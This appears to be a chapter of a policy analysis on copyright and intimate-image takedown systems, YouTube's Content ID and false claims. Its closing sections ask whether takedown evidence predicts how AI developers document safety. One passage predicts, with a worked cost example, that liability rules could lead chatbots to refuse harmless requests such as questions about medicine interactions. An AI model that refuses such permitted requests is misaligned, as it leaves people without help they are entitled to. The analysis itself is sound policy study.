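Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music video parodies, a kind of work that copyright law often protects, uploaded to YouTube in 2012. Four years later, 40.8% had gone. Copyright notices accounted for 32.9% of those disappearances, or about 13% of the original sample. Some of those removals were probably correct, since a parody that puts new words over the original recording may need a license for it. Sabine Jacques and colleagues attributed 32.1% of takedowns to algorithms and 6.4% to manual action,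 so software probably made most of the decisions.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires platforms to try to prevent infringing uploads, and critics predicted that platforms would block too much. *Mandate to overblock* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) tested this by comparing Germany, where the rule took effect on August 1, 2021, with France, where it took effect on November 24. The study looked in 2022 for 83,676 YouTube videos that had been online in 2019.

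By then 6,311 videos had gone. YouTube labelled only eight of them as removed after a copyright complaint, but many copyright removals appear under other labels. If YouTube closes a channel after three infringements, for example, the channel's videos are labelled "account deleted". The two researchers therefore counted a disappearance as probably due to copyright if the label was vague and the video was in a heavily policed category, such as music or film. They excluded videos that had become private. Of the rest, 64% of the German disappearances and 40% of the French ones met both conditions.

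The 24-percentage-point gap between Germany and France is far too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with Article 17. The test relies on genre, so it would also count gaming videos that Germans deleted themselves. The German rule was in force for only the last eleven months of the three years counted, and a head start of less than four months over France seems short for a gap that size. Dergacheva and Katzenbach say they can't prove the cause, but they consider the early German law the most plausible explanation, partly because French users visit pirate sites more often and should have lost more videos. Even a firm result would only show that platforms removed more, and some of the extra removals would have been correct.

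### Why uploaders rarely object

Counter-notices are supposed to correct these mistakes. Reddit received 688 in the first half of 2026, about one for every 376 items it removed. It accepted 221 as valid and restored 599 items. Many of the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed had never received a counter-notice. One large sender of notices could remember seven in total. Five pointed out real errors, and the other two came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that presumably weren't worried about being taken to court in the US.

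Rightsholders can reasonably say that infringers don't object to removals because they know they are infringing. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren's study of requests to remove Israeli pages from Google's search results supports this view. Among the requests that really concerned copyright, at least 88% pointed to clear infringement and 5% to probably lawful material.

Other evidence suggests that people with good claims stay silent too. Jon Penney asked 1,296 people to imagine receiving a takedown notice, and only 34% said they would challenge one they believed was wrong. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing, plausibly because a counter-notice gives the complainant the uploader's name, address and telephone number. To challenge a notice she thinks a former partner sent, a woman would have to tell him where she lives. Owners of web pages that vanish from search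 results may not know about the notice, since Section 512 doesn't require search engines to tell them.

People object much more often when objecting is easier. In a 2020 survey for the French Ministry of Culture, 58% of users whose upload a platform had blocked said they had challenged the latest block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. About a third of blocked users therefore got their material back. To dispute a block, users usually fill in the platform's own form, without swearing an oath or consenting to be sued in a federal court. The answers are self-reported, and people may remember successful challenges better than failed ones.

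The number of counter-notices alone doesn't show how well the procedure corrects wrongful removals. If 0.5% of Reddit's removals were wrong, that would be about 1,300 items, and the 599 it restored would be nearly half of them. If 5% were wrong, that would be about 12,900 items, and Reddit would have restored fewer than one in twenty.

Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested different incentives in a laboratory experiment where participants played platforms and creators. Under rules like today's, the platforms removed too much and the creators seldom objected. Participants didn't have to reveal a home address or risk a lawsuit, so fear can't fully explain why creators seldom object.

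They then added an independent body to settle disputes. A creator paid a deposit to bring a challenge, and if the creator won, the deposit was returned and the platform paid. Platforms made fewer mistakes, creators earned more, and the number of correctly decided cases rose significantly. Disputes make wrong removals more expensive for the host. In the invented example above, if losing a dispute costs the host $60 and half of wronged uploaders bring one, a wrong removal costs it $35 on average instead of $5. The host now does best to remove only when it thinks the notice is at least 70% likely to be right. Removing everything unread would cost it $10.50 per notice, so the $5 review is worth paying for.

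Real disputes are messier than laboratory ones, because an arbitrator may misjudge fair use and a deposit may deter a teenager who has done nothing unlawful. Still, the experiment is some of the better evidence that the rule causes over-removal and that a different rule could reduce it.

### Whether infringement fell

In the interviews, both services and rightsholders valued being able to remove an infringing copy without going to court. Several services put it more strongly, and one said that companies like it "live or die" by the safe harbor. Rightsholders were less satisfied and described takedown as a way to manage infringement rather than solve it, especially when the site is large and abroad. They have to find every copy themselves, and another may appear as soon as one is removed.

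Reposting frustrates copyright owners because it can keep a work online most of the time even when hosts remove copies quickly. Suppose an owner takes six days to find a pirated film, the host takes two days to remove it, and someone posts it again a day later. The film is online for eight days out of every nine, or 89% of the time. If the host removed it instantly, the film would still be online for six days out of seven, or 86%. Finding it within a day would help more, cutting the figure to 75% even if the host still took two days to remove it. Owners therefore ask for "stay-down" rules, which would make a host block new copies of anything it has removed. These rules depend on matching software, which also makes mistakes.

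The number of notices is a very poor measure of the amount of piracy. Copyright owners had asked Google to remove 21.3 billion links from its search results by November 28, 2026, according to Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, reported about 10 million links a day in late September but only 4,116 on October 2, and book piracy is unlikely to have stopped overnight.

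Removal counts are also weak evidence of whether infringement fell. Three of the ten most reported sites of 2026 were web addresses for Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Each drew about 84 million requests, and Google removed between 90% and 97% of the links. The books stayed online because a search engine can remove only its links to them.

Sales are a better measure, since lost sales are much of the harm that owners complain about. The economist Imke Reimers, in *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (2016), studied book sales before and after a publisher paid a company to find pirated copies and have them removed. Sales of the protected e-books rose by about 14%, while sales of printed editions didn't change measurably, as one would expect if piracy mainly replaces the closest legal substitute. This is good evidence that notices can help an owner who pays for constant searching,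 but it is little evidence of whether they help a photographer who searches for her own pictures in her spare time.

Research on the closure of whole sites gives mixed results. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014), by Brett Danaher and Michael Smith, found that two film studios' digital revenue was 6.5% to 8.5% higher in the months after the US government shut Megaupload. *Catch Me If You Can* (2018), by Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert, studied the closure of kino.to, a German streaming site that police raided in 2011. Piracy fell only briefly, users moved to other sites, and few turned to paid services. Both closures were criminal enforcement, which does far more than a notice can, so the kino.to result suggests that removing single links may achieve little.

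In its 2020 review of Section 512, the US Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress intended in 1998 had shifted against rightsholders. But it proposed clarifying the statute instead of replacing it, and wanted more study before anyone adopted stay-down rules. It also criticized the wait of 10 to 14 business days after a counter-notice, which is long for someone whose lawful work is offline and short for an owner who has to prepare a lawsuit. The review drew largely on public comments, hearings and court decisions, so it is better evidence of who was dissatisfied than of how much infringement there was.

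### A 48-hour rule for intimate images

The US Congress has since extended notice and takedown to intimate images published without consent. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes publishing such images a crime, including those made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them when the person shown, or that person's agent, asks. The platform rules took effect on May 19, 2026. They matter to anyone judging documented procedures because they still rely on notices but omit most of the earlier checks on them.

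| | Section 512 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Hosts that want the safe harbor | All covered platforms |
| Time to remove | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Other copies | No duty to look | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Uploader's right to reply | Counter-notice | None required |
| False requests | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | No penalty in the Act |
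| Removing lawful material in good faith | Host protected if it follows the steps | Platform protected |
| Wrongly refusing | May lose the safe harbor for that material | Up to $53,088 per violation |

A valid request under the Take It Down Act needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent. The Act also applies beyond social networks. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) mentions messaging tools and video games.

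Suppose again that a wrong removal costs a platform $5, and that the government penalizes only one wrong refusal in a thousand. A wrong refusal then costs about $53 on average, so the platform should remove an image unless it is more than 91% sure the request is wrong. Techdirt (2026) predicted a "remove first, ask questions never" approach, with consensual adult material and posts by transgender people at particular risk. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims of this abuse, also criticized the lack of safeguards against false complaints.

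The imbalance is easier to defend here than in copyright. A song that stays online for an extra week costs its owner some money, while a nude image may reach a victim's employer or children within hours. A platform also can't tell from the picture whether the person shown agreed to its publication, so the request may be its only evidence. But the same uncertainty makes a false request hard to spot, and the Act gives the uploader no right to explain.

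Before the new rules applied, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested whether legal pressure speeds up removal. They made realistic nude images of people who don't exist and posted 50 of them on X. They reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under X's own ban on non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks, according to Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*.

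This is one of the few tests of under-removal. It covers only one platform, but the difference is too large to be chance. X accepted every copyright claim, even though the claimants were invented. The images broke X's rules and should have been removed, but X seems to have responded to the type of complaint rather than the content of the images. Li expects the Act to produce removals for the same reason, and worries about what else will be removed.

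### The first months

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platform rules. When enforcement began, it announced that it had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, and had opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026) has since advised victims to report any platform that hasn't acted after 48 hours. The FTC has also arranged a session on the law for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). These steps make the procedure better known but don't show whether it works.

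Most platforms did at least build the procedure. For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked 16 apps and websites three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report such images on all but Apple's App Store. Some of the forms were hard to find, and Bluesky's seemed to require an account, which is a problem for victims who have never used the site.

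Reporting forms are easy to count, but they don't guarantee that a platform removes an image. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) examined the reporting steps on seven platforms and found them confusing and burdensome. Most of the platforms kept a reported image visible while they considered the report. Sometimes a platform hid the image from the victim who had reported it but left it visible to everyone else. The study covered design and policy, so it doesn't show how many images the platforms removed within 48 hours.

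Companies will have some of the evidence themselves. The FTC expects platforms to keep tools and tracking processes that help document compliance, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026). A platform's log could show that a request arrived at 9:00 on Monday and the image was removed by 16:00 on Tuesday, which would satisfy the Act's deadline. However, the log could look the same if the request was false.

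The Act doesn't oblige platforms to publish any of this. Techdirt asked them to report how many requests they receive, what share they reject, how long removal takes and how many images they later restore. The number of restored images would be the most useful figure but also the least reliable, because a platform that offers no appeal will restore almost nothing. In *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (Axios, 2026), Omny Miranda Martone, head of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, said lawsuits might force platforms to disclose some of the information.

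The rule is weakest against the tools that make the images. In May 2026 the FTC warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, that they seemed to be breaking the law by having no process for victims to request removal. A service could resolve that complaint by adding a request form and honoring the requests. Harlan and colleagues think the Act is also unclear about AI companies that make such images possible but don't host what users post.

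The duty to remove copies helps when people repost a single stolen photograph, but it covers only known identical copies, and a generator can make a new picture each time. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok produced 3 million sexualized images within days of X adding its image editor to the site's main interface in late 2025. Someone whose face appears in several of them has to find and report each one.

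## Content ID and who benefits from an automated procedure

Someone who wants a stolen picture or song taken down normally has to find it first. For a few thousand copyright owners, YouTube does the searching through Content ID, a system that Section 512 doesn't require. Content ID compares uploads with files the owners have supplied, then blocks a matching video, gives the owner its viewing figures, or runs advertisements on it and pays the owner.

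### Why YouTube built it

In 2006 YouTube licensed matching technology from Audible Magic, according to *Do You See What I See?* (2022). Google bought YouTube later that year. In March 2007 Viacom sued for $1 billion, and that October YouTube launched its own matching system. Media companies knew of nearly 100,000 infringing clips on the site, according to *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024). If each clip had copied a different work, statutory damages could have ranged from $75 million to $15 billion.

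In 2013 a federal court in New York held that the number of clips alone did not disqualify YouTube from the safe harbor. YouTube had to decide what to build six years earlier, without knowing how the court would rule.

Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, points out that safe harbors can discourage monitoring, because a platform that finds infringement and does nothing may be liable. He thinks platforms pay for filters anyway, partly to avoid litigation and prepare for stricter laws, but mainly because they keep a share of the advertising money.

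### From reference file to legal notice

Suppose a record label owns a recording, and Ana uses 40 seconds of it in a holiday video. The label is a Content ID partner, so it has given YouTube a reference file (a copy of the recording) and details of who owns the rights in which countries. YouTube uses the file to make a fingerprint, a compact summary that software can compare with other recordings. Echoprint, a similar open-source tool, builds its fingerprints from the relative timing of beat-like sounds.

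When Ana uploads her video, the software finds the match and applies the action the label chose in advance. The label can block the video, monetize it or just track its audience, with a different choice for each country. Nobody at the label has to watch the video. The system can hold uncertain matches until a person checks them, but more than 99% of claims in the second half of 2023 came from automated detection, according to YouTube's *Transparency Report*. A claim can also arrive long after the upload, because new reference files and changes to the software produce new matches.

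Ana can leave the claim alone, cut or mute the song, replace it, or in some cases share the revenue. If she has a license or thinks her use is lawful, she can dispute the claim. The dispute goes to the label, and YouTube doesn't mediate, according to its *Learn about Content ID claims*. The label has 30 days to release the claim or uphold it, and the claim lapses if the label doesn't answer. If the label upholds it, Ana can appeal, and the label then has seven days to either release the claim or send a legal removal request.

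Ana's case only now enters the procedure that Congress wrote. The removal puts a copyright strike on her channel, and three strikes within 90 days close it. The label can schedule the removal a week ahead, which gives her time to withdraw the appeal and avoid the strike. If the video comes down, she can still send a counter-notice.

YouTube published a count of how many claims reached each stage in the second half of 2023:

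| Stage | Who acts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Usually software, following the owner's preset choice | 1,016,137,305 |
| Dispute | Uploader | 4,180,335 |
| Appeal (including 94,343 that skipped the dispute stage) | Uploader | 179,008 |
| Removal after a failed appeal | Owner | 13,486 |
| Counter-notice | Uploader | 2,996 |

About one claim in 75,000 led to a legal removal by this route, and one in 340,000 led to a counter-notice. YouTube's private rules determined the outcome of nearly all the other claims.

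### 2.5 billion claims, and 8.7 million reversals

In 2025 Content ID processed 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. These claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. YouTube had approved 7,626 rightsholders to use the system, and the 4,454 who used it averaged about 560,000 claims each. The public web form was used by 295,531 rightsholders. Rightsholders chose to monetize more than 90% of Content ID claims, and had received over $12 billion in advertising revenue from the system by December 2024.

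Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%, and 67.42% of those disputes succeeded. About 8.7 million claims were therefore reversed, which is roughly 24,000 a day and 0.35% of all claims. Content ID's true error rate could be lower or higher than 0.35%.

It could be lower because YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the owner releases the claim or doesn't answer in time. A label that owns the song may let its claim on a video with 40 views lapse because replying isn't worth the time. The published totals combine the two outcomes, so nobody outside YouTube can tell how many owners admitted a mistake and how many didn't reply.

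It could be much higher because some people with wrong claims never dispute them. Even if every reversed claim was wrong, the total depends heavily on how many uploaders in that position object and win:

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders get reversed | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 17 million | 0.7% |
| One in 10 | 87 million | 3.5% |
| One in 100 | 866 million | 35% |

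The dispute figures are consistent with any of these rows. Many uploaders have little reason to object, because the video usually stays online and may never have earned anything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes mandatory filters, argues in a white paper that fear is a large part of why uploaders don't dispute claims. A dispute draws the copyright owner's attention to the video, and the owner can send a removal request at any stage.

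EFF's best example is a video that New York University's law school posted in January 2020. It showed a panel of music experts playing parts of songs to explain how they judge similarity, and Content ID flagged it. The school's copyright specialists were certain the video was lawful, but they couldn't work out whether the school might lose its channel if its dispute failed. The claims eventually disappeared without explanation.

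Contesting a claim seems to be less risky than uploaders fear. In the second half of 2023, they contested about 4.3 million claims, and only 0.3% of those disputes ended in a removal after a failed appeal. But the uploaders who contested were probably the most confident ones. Of those who lost an appeal, five times as many cancelled it or deleted the video as let the removal go ahead, and some of those who cancelled or deleted may have been right about the law. Other creators complain in public and may never file a dispute. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines videos in which creators describe and challenge the claims against them.

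Comparing tools doesn't settle the question either. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of removals made through the web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID. YouTube notes that uploaders push back most against the most widely available tools, and false claims are certainly common on the web form. But a removal takes down the video and adds a strike, so the uploader has much more to lose by not contesting it. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of the Content ID claims that partners made by hand in 2024, against 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may make more mistakes than the software, or they may be handling harder cases that it missed.

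After YouTube released its first figures in 2021, *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, was subtitled "Overblocking is real". Because owners monetize most claims, a wrong claim more often diverts money than hides a video. A count of deleted videos would not include the harm from diverted money.

### Uploads with a known answer

Researchers have tested Content ID with their own uploads, as they did with hosts. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos in private mode. Their public abstract, from 2025, reports an over-enforcement rate of 45% (videos flagged that should have been left alone) and an under-enforcement rate of 45% (videos missed that should have been flagged). Content ID also failed to reflect regional differences in copyright protection, even though a work can be free to use in one country and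 protected in another.

Such rates are usually read as shares of the videos that deserved no claim and of those that deserved one. Read that way, Content ID flagged 55% of the videos it should have flagged and 45% of those it shouldn't have, which is barely better than chance. It can't perform that badly on a current hit from a major label. The study found that enforcement was more effective for major labels' works than for independent ones, and it attributed the over-enforcement to copyright trolls (people who claim works they don't own). It described the matching technology itself as advanced.

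The share of ordinary claims that are wrong can differ from 45%, because it depends on how many uploads contain someone else's protected music. Suppose people upload 1,000 videos, 500 of which contain such music. At the study's rates, Content ID makes 275 correct claims and 225 wrong ones, so 45% of its claims are wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 contain protected music, it makes 495 correct claims and 45 wrong ones, and the share falls to 8%. Both figures are far above 0.35%, but estimating the rate for all of YouTube would require knowing what people actually upload.

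*Algorithmic (In)Tolerance* (Berkowitz, 2023) describes a narrower experiment, which set out to measure how often Content ID and Facebook's equivalent, Rights Manager, wrongly flag Beethoven's music. Beethoven's compositions are in the public domain, but a modern recording of one can have an owner. Two pianists who play the same sonata play the same notes in the same order, so software may mistake one performance for the other. Berkowitz describes such mistakes as occasional, but an independent musician affected by one can lose income and has to spend time challenging it. Classical music is close to the hardest case for fingerprinting, so an error rate for Beethoven would be a poor guide to the rate for films or pop songs.

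Content ID can also miss infringing videos on a large scale. The research firm Adalytics found pirated films on YouTube with more than 250 million views in total, according to TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows*. More than 200,000 people had watched a copy of Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*, which had just reached cinemas in May 2025. A YouTube spokesperson replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year. That figure does not show how many infringing videos the system missed.

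### Claims by people who don't own the work

A fingerprint can show that two recordings match, but it cannot show who owns them or whether a use is licensed. As EFF points out, a creator who has paid to use a song may therefore still get a claim.

Some false claims are accidents. A news channel once submitted a broadcast that included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against everyone else who used the footage, including NASA. A YouTube team uses software and manual review to look for such files and asks the partner to correct them. If the partner doesn't respond, YouTube deletes the file and releases every claim that depended on it. This is a much better remedy than a counter-notice, because one correction can remove claims from thousands of videos whose uploaders never complained. But the same scale means that a dishonest partner of average size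 could make more than half a million false claims in a year.

Dishonest claimants can also file claims through a Content ID partner. In 2026 someone filed claims against videos by Murphy Campbell, a North Carolina folk singer who had recorded songs that have been out of copyright for over a century. The claims came through the Content ID access of a distributor called Vydia, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). Separately, someone had uploaded AI-generated covers of her songs to Campbell's Spotify profile.

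A case from October 2026 went further. Media Nov Records posts AI-generated videos on some 500 YouTube channels, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026). It also sells a tool that files takedowns automatically. The company told YouTube that it owned Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). When a reporter emailed Media Nov, it dropped the claim within minutes, saying that the video had no views, though it had 125,000.

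That was a removal request, not a Content ID claim, so the limits on Content ID access couldn't have prevented it. But it shows the same weakness, because the procedure ran from start to finish and neither company checked who had made the recording until a journalist asked.

### Owners, rivals and small creators

Large copyright owners and YouTube gain the most from Content ID. Grosse Ruse-Khan cites an estimate that YouTube keeps 40% to 50% of the advertising money from claimed videos. If that share held throughout, YouTube kept between $8 billion and $12 billion, on top of the $12 billion paid to owners. Even a 20% share would have come to $3 billion. YouTube puts the cost of developing and running all its copyright tools at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the system probably paid for itself many times over, even without counting any lawsuits it prevented.

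Viewers and uploaders benefit too, because an owner who earns money from a fan's video has a reason to leave it online. Without that option, many owners would presumably have such videos removed. But the 90% figure overstates how many claimed videos stay up, because YouTube blocks any vertical video of one to three minutes with an active claim, even if the owner chose to monetize it.

The money from monetized uploads doesn't always make up for an owner's lost sales. An agreement between YouTube and the German royalty collecting society made large numbers of songs available in users' uploads at once, and Wloemert et al. (2024) used the change to study 600,000 songs by 38,000 artists. The uploads raised demand for most songs on other streaming services, but reduced it for hits and new releases by enough to make the overall effect on revenue negative. An owner with Content ID can block a new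 single and monetize older songs, while an owner with only the web form can only remove a video or leave it up.

Who has access to Content ID therefore matters. YouTube reserves it for owners whose work people often repost and who have the resources to run it. More than three million channels have a simpler tool that finds copies of their videos, but they can't use it to collect advertising money from those copies. Smaller owners can reach Content ID through service providers that manage rights for others, which partly answers the charge that the system excludes them. The claims against Campbell also entered the system this way.

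YouTube defends its restrictions on access to Content ID by noting that the rate of attempted abuse is more than ten times as high in its web form as in its other removal tools. But YouTube counts Content ID claims separately from removal requests, so that comparison doesn't measure false claims in Content ID. *Out of Tune?* attributes much of the imbalance it found to the access rules. If this is right, the rules keep out many honest small owners without keeping out enough dishonest claimants. Opening the system to everyone would presumably help both groups, so checking what each partner claims to own looks more useful than changing the number of partners.

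EFF thinks a legal duty to filter would secure YouTube's dominance, because no competitor could afford such a system or match its payments to owners. The claim about affording a system is the weaker one, since a new site can buy technology to identify copyrighted material from Audible Magic, YouTube's original supplier, which also serves Facebook, SoundCloud, Twitch and Tumblr. The payments are much harder to match. A site with few advertisers has little to offer an owner in return for leaving a video up, so the same filter would probably block more there than on YouTube. Creators who dislike YouTube's rules then have fewer places to go, so their staying is poor evidence that they accept the rules.

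Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, recognizes that automated enforcement can reduce infringement and let platforms tolerate more of what users post. He objects that platforms and rightsholders settle the terms between themselves, including how much room to leave for fair use. Congress can change Section 512 and courts can interpret it, but Ana's dispute with her label depends on a contract between the label and YouTube that she has never seen.

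### AI-made faces, voices and music

YouTube now applies a similar procedure to AI imitations of people, with a person rather than a film or song as the reference. Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026) describes how someone enrolls their face, YouTube scans new uploads for AI-altered videos of it, and the person reviews the matches and can request removal. Diab (2026), a YouTube executive, announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that YouTube began extending this to singing voices on December 4, 2026. Artists can request a match's removal or leave it up. Diab presented Content ID as the model because it had turned one of the music industry's biggest worries into a source of income.

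So far the new tools lack that source of income. A likeness claim can block a video but offers neither side a share of the revenue, according to Rijo's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026). The person whose face or voice is used can therefore only tolerate the video or try to have it removed, the same choice that copyright owners had before Content ID. A wrong claim does less damage to the uploader's channel than a copyright removal because it carries no strike.

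In August 2026 YouTube announced four grounds for disputing a likeness claim: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; it contains no AI alteration; or the person doesn't appear in it. A reviewer can check most of these against a signed release or the original recording. Deciding whether a video is parody takes judgment, and a politician who dislikes a satirical video has a reason to file a claim against it. YouTube hasn't disclosed how many likeness disputes succeed, so outsiders lack even the limited evidence available for Content ID.

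AI has also given uploaders a way to avoid disputes. Since November 2026, creators outside the European Economic Area have been able to clear a music claim by replacing the song with one of four AI-generated instrumentals, according to Rijo's *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (2026). This is convenient for someone who used a label's song without permission. A folk singer facing a false claim could also do this, but her video would lose her own recording and the false claim would not be recorded as disputed.

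## Deciding how far the takedown evidence applies to AI developers

One email from a reporter ended the false claim on Samantha Shokin's folk song, but nobody outside Brackwater could check its Model Report so easily. This difference matters for proposals to extend the takedown bargain to AI, such as Lin and Guan's. They accept that generative AI does not fit the old assumption of a passive service storing other people's files, but they would still grant immunity in exchange for documented duties. The errors in the takedown system are evidence against such a plan only if a company describing its own product would have similar reasons to make them.

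### A notice and a safety record compared

| | Takedown notice | AI developer's safety record |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The rightsholder, or a company it hires | The developer |
| Whose conduct it describes | The uploader's | The developer's own |
| When | After the upload | Mostly before release |
| Who can test it | Anyone who has the notice, while the page exists | The developer, the AI Office and sometimes an outside evaluator |
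| Who pays for an error | The uploader or the rightsholder | Users and bystanders, and the developer if a claim or fine succeeds |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Usually, by restoring or removing the file | Often not, as with a death or a stolen model |
| How often the decision repeats | Millions of times a day | A few releases a year |

A careless rightsholder accuses someone of too much, but a developer reports on its own model, so its careless errors will probably be omissions. Omissions are also harder to catch than false accusations. A reviewer can compare a notice that names the wrong film with the film itself, but if a Model Report never mentions heart patients, the reviewer has nothing to compare unless they already suspect a problem with those patients.

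Error rates in developers' reports are hard to estimate because there are few releases. Urban and colleagues had 108 million takedown requests to sample from. Fifteen developers that each released four major models a year would produce 60 reports. If 4.2% of them were seriously wrong, matching the share of web-search requests that named the wrong material, there would be two or three bad reports, and a researcher who read ten at random would probably find none. But a regulator could read all 60 closely, which Google can't do with its notices.

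Records written before release matter more for AI than for copyright, because a host can restore a removed video, while the death of a patient who stopped his medication on a model's advice is irreversible. The takedown studies can't show whether such a record prevents harm, because a takedown notice always comes after the upload.

Whenever someone asks a chatbot a question, the developer's training and filters determine whether it answers or refuses. AI developers make this kind of decision as often as hosts decide on notices. It is also much closer to a host's decision than a developer's other decisions are, so the evidence on over-removal applies best here.

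### What the takedown evidence predicts

Four problems in the takedown system suggest things to look for in AI. The differences between the two regimes weaken some of these predictions.

| Takedown problem | Prediction for AI | Effect of the differences | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent notices that nobody had checked | Developers write a lot and check little | Weaker, except for vague statements | The same wording for different models, or tests that no model could fail |
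| Hosts removed lawful material | Models refuse harmless requests | Still strong where only harmful answers bring liability | Refusals of harmless questions that rise after a new law or lawsuit |
| Reviewing notices strained small hosts | Paperwork favors large developers | Weaker for systemic-risk duties | Small companies leaving a market because of the paperwork |
| People used notices against rivals and critics | People use complaints to silence a chatbot | Weaker unless complaints bring automatic removal | Successful complaints about true statements |

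Enforcement companies sent notices in bulk because each one might remove another pirated copy, and a false one had almost no consequences for them. A developer gains little from writing a second risk assessment once the regulator has accepted the first. False statements are also riskier for a developer, because Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information in answer to a request. Vague statements are much safer, so the most likely bad record is a truthful document that commits the developer to nothing. Length is a poor guide to effort, since a language model can draft a hundred pages in minutes.

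A hypothetical example shows how needless refusals could arise. Suppose an answer about mixing two medicines is worth $1 to the person asking and earns the company 5 cents. One answer in 10 million leads to a $1 million judgment, an average of 10 cents an answer. The company therefore loses an average of 5 cents per answer and does better to refuse, even though the answer is worth 90 cents more than the harm it risks. But if refusing drives away enough subscribers to cost the company 15 cents a question, it does better to answer. Hosts lose less by removing material, since most uploaders pay them nothing.

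The liability rule also matters. Europe's Product Liability Directive makes developers pay for injuries but not for unhelpful refusals, so it could encourage this kind of caution. SB 3444, the stalled Illinois bill, would have the opposite effect for the disasters it covers.

A fixed documentation cost of $3 million a year would take 0.03% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 15% at one with $20 million. But the AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models that only well-funded companies can train. Paperwork can also take little time. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash report one expert's guess that a US rule on chemical accidents took managers close to 100,000 hours a year, an average of less than seven hours for each of the more than 15,000 facilities it covered. The article is pessimistic about small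 firms for a different reason, that many lack the staff and money to make a management system meaningful.

A false copyright complaint to an AI developer is less likely to succeed than a false takedown notice, because the Code of Practice doesn't tie immunity to removal. Some people will still try. A fraudster who had a newspaper article removed from search results could ask a chatbot's developer to block his name as well, and adding a name to a filter is less work than investigating. A law that copied Section 512 and made immunity depend on acting on complaints would give developers the same incentive that platforms have to comply without checking whether a complaint is true.

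### Meat plants that wrote their own safety plans

Food and chemical plants have had duties much like the AI Act's since the 1990s. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe this approach, in which the law requires firms to find their own hazards and plan their own controls. They think it suits problems where regulators can't cheaply measure the harm, and where firms differ too much or change too fast for regulators to prescribe one technology. Frontier AI fits both conditions well.

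The same conditions make evasion easier. A regulator that can't measure the harm will struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer point out that when only the firm knows enough to find a hazard, it may be able to leave that hazard out of its plan with the least risk of being caught.

Since the late 1990s, US meat and poultry plants have had to list the hazards at each stage of processing and choose points at which to control those hazards. They set a limit for each point and record whether they stayed within it. For cooked sausage, the point might be the oven, with a minimum temperature as the limit. An AI safety framework has much the same structure, with dangerous capability levels in place of temperatures.

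The plans were often poor. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. It had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees seafood, visited fish processors only once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so the inspectors just read the records.

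Meat still became safer. Salmonella became about 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such before-and-after figures don't rule out other causes. One likely cause is that the 1996 rules also set limits for Salmonella, so plants had reason to care about their results as well as their plans. The AI Act has no comparable test of the finished product against a limit set by the regulator.

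The study's other two examples are weaker evidence. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the two federal accident-planning rules came only in 1992. Massachusetts gave a planning law partial credit for an 87% cut in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states also beat the national average without such a law.

### Pollution plans in 14 states

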